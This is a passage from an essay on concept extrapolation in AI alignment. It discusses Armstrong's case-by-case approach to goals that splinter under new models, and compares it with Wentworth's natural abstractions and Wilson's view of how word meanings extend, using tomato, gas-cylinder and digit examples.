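In large cylinders, there is no need to specify whether "full" means a certain amount of gas or a certain pressure. In small ones, filling to 50 bar and filling with one mole are different instructions. The better equation shows the difference but does not determine which meaning to use. A customer paying for gas should want the amount, and an engineer worried about a cylinder bursting should want the pressure.

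Not every change of model has this effect. Armstrong puts the cases on a continuum, from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to changes in basic physics. The idea of energy in Newton's physics had one clear successor in special relativity, but the everyday idea of temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the study of how warmth feels.

### Extending a concept case by case

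Armstrong proposes that an AI system should handle each break when it occurs, and he does not try to define a goal for every possible world. The system should detect when features that used to go together have separated, work out several versions of its goal that fit its old instructions, and then ask people which they want or act cautiously until this is clear.

He gives Filan the example of a system trained on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The system could fit this training data by using either the face or the word. Given a smiling face marked "sad", it should produce both interpretations instead of silently using one.

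This still requires a way to choose which candidates to consider. Armstrong describes a simpler task in which each picture shows two handwritten digits, one above the other. In training, two zeros are labelled "zero" and two ones are labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could tell the pictures apart by any curve in either digit. Unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can vary separately. If the unlabelled pictures instead mixed the left and right halves of digits, they would suggest different candidates. New, unlabelled data can therefore show where a concept might split.

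One objection is that a concept can fail without any change of model. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs. If it then receives a picture of a white cat, it will probably label it "dog", even though it still takes pictures as input and uses the same labels and internal rule. A safeguard that checks for changes in the system's own model would therefore miss the error, while one that checks for unusual inputs might catch it.

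Armstrong replies that much the same methods can help with both problems. Unlabelled pictures of white cats could lead the classifier to separate colour from shape, as with the digits. This works if the classifier receives such pictures before the decision matters and can represent the animal's shape separately from its colour. The objection still seems right about the definition, because a system can move outside its training data without adopting a finer model.

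Water in narrow gaps shows the same problem in engineering. In a gap of about a nanometre, water's single dielectric constant becomes two, one across the gap and one along it, so the concept has splintered in Armstrong's sense. Once an engineer specifies what to calculate, physics determines which value to use. The capacitance between the two walls depends on the value across the gap, and using the bulk value would make the answer about forty times too large. But an engineer had no reason to look for two values until researchers measured them. Armstrong's formal set-up describes well how the old concept relates to its successors, but only once someone has the finer model.

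### Does a goal already cover the new case?

If the firm that sorts tomatoes never said what to do with a variety that stays green when ripe, is there already a right answer?

On Wentworth's approach, the concept of ripeness may extend in an obvious way to the new variety of tomato. In ordinary tomatoes, ripeness accounts for much of the connection between redness, softness and sweetness, and each is a fair guide to it. In the new variety, softness and sweetness still go together but redness no longer goes with them. Anyone who explains the remaining connection is likely to arrive at something close to ripeness. However, the theorem applies only where two people already make the same predictions, and a network trained on photographs of red tomatoes has predicted nothing about the sweetness of green ones. The theorem also can't show that the firm wanted ripeness. A firm that supplies tomatoes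 for cookery book photographs may have cared only about redness.

Jenner and colleagues describe "an especially fortunate world" in which human values are themselves natural abstractions. Most AI systems would then learn those values, and even simple alignment methods might work. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives no reason to expect such a world, since it applies only to concepts already shown to meet its two conditions.

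Wilson denies that a word's past use settles how it applies in every future case. As Brandom explains, people extending a word try to keep their trusted measurements, the conclusions they usually draw from the word and the purposes it serves. When these conflict, often only experience can show which should take priority. The result is not arbitrary, because some extensions work better than others, but people tend to treat the successful extension afterwards as what the word had meant all along. If Wilson is right, even careful managers at the firm could not have written a complete definition of "ripe" at the start, because part of its meaning did not exist yet.

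Armstrong's view is closer to Wilson's than to Wentworth's. He tells Filan that there is no "true essence of human value" for an AI system to discover, although some extensions of our values are clearly better than others. His favourite example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The later movement contradicted what the phrase's writers intended, but he counts it as a successful extension of their principle. He offers no general test of success, and thinks that how well such extensions will work for AI is more a question for experiment than for theory.

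Armstrong also distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't fully expressed from those they have never settled, and this distinction affects what an AI system should ask. If the tomato firm has always sold to people who want to eat its tomatoes, a few labelled photographs of green ripe ones will give the network the information it needs. The gas supplier may never have settled its preference, in which case it has to decide what purpose the label "full" serves before anyone can label a half-litre cylinder of carbon dioxide at 40 bar.
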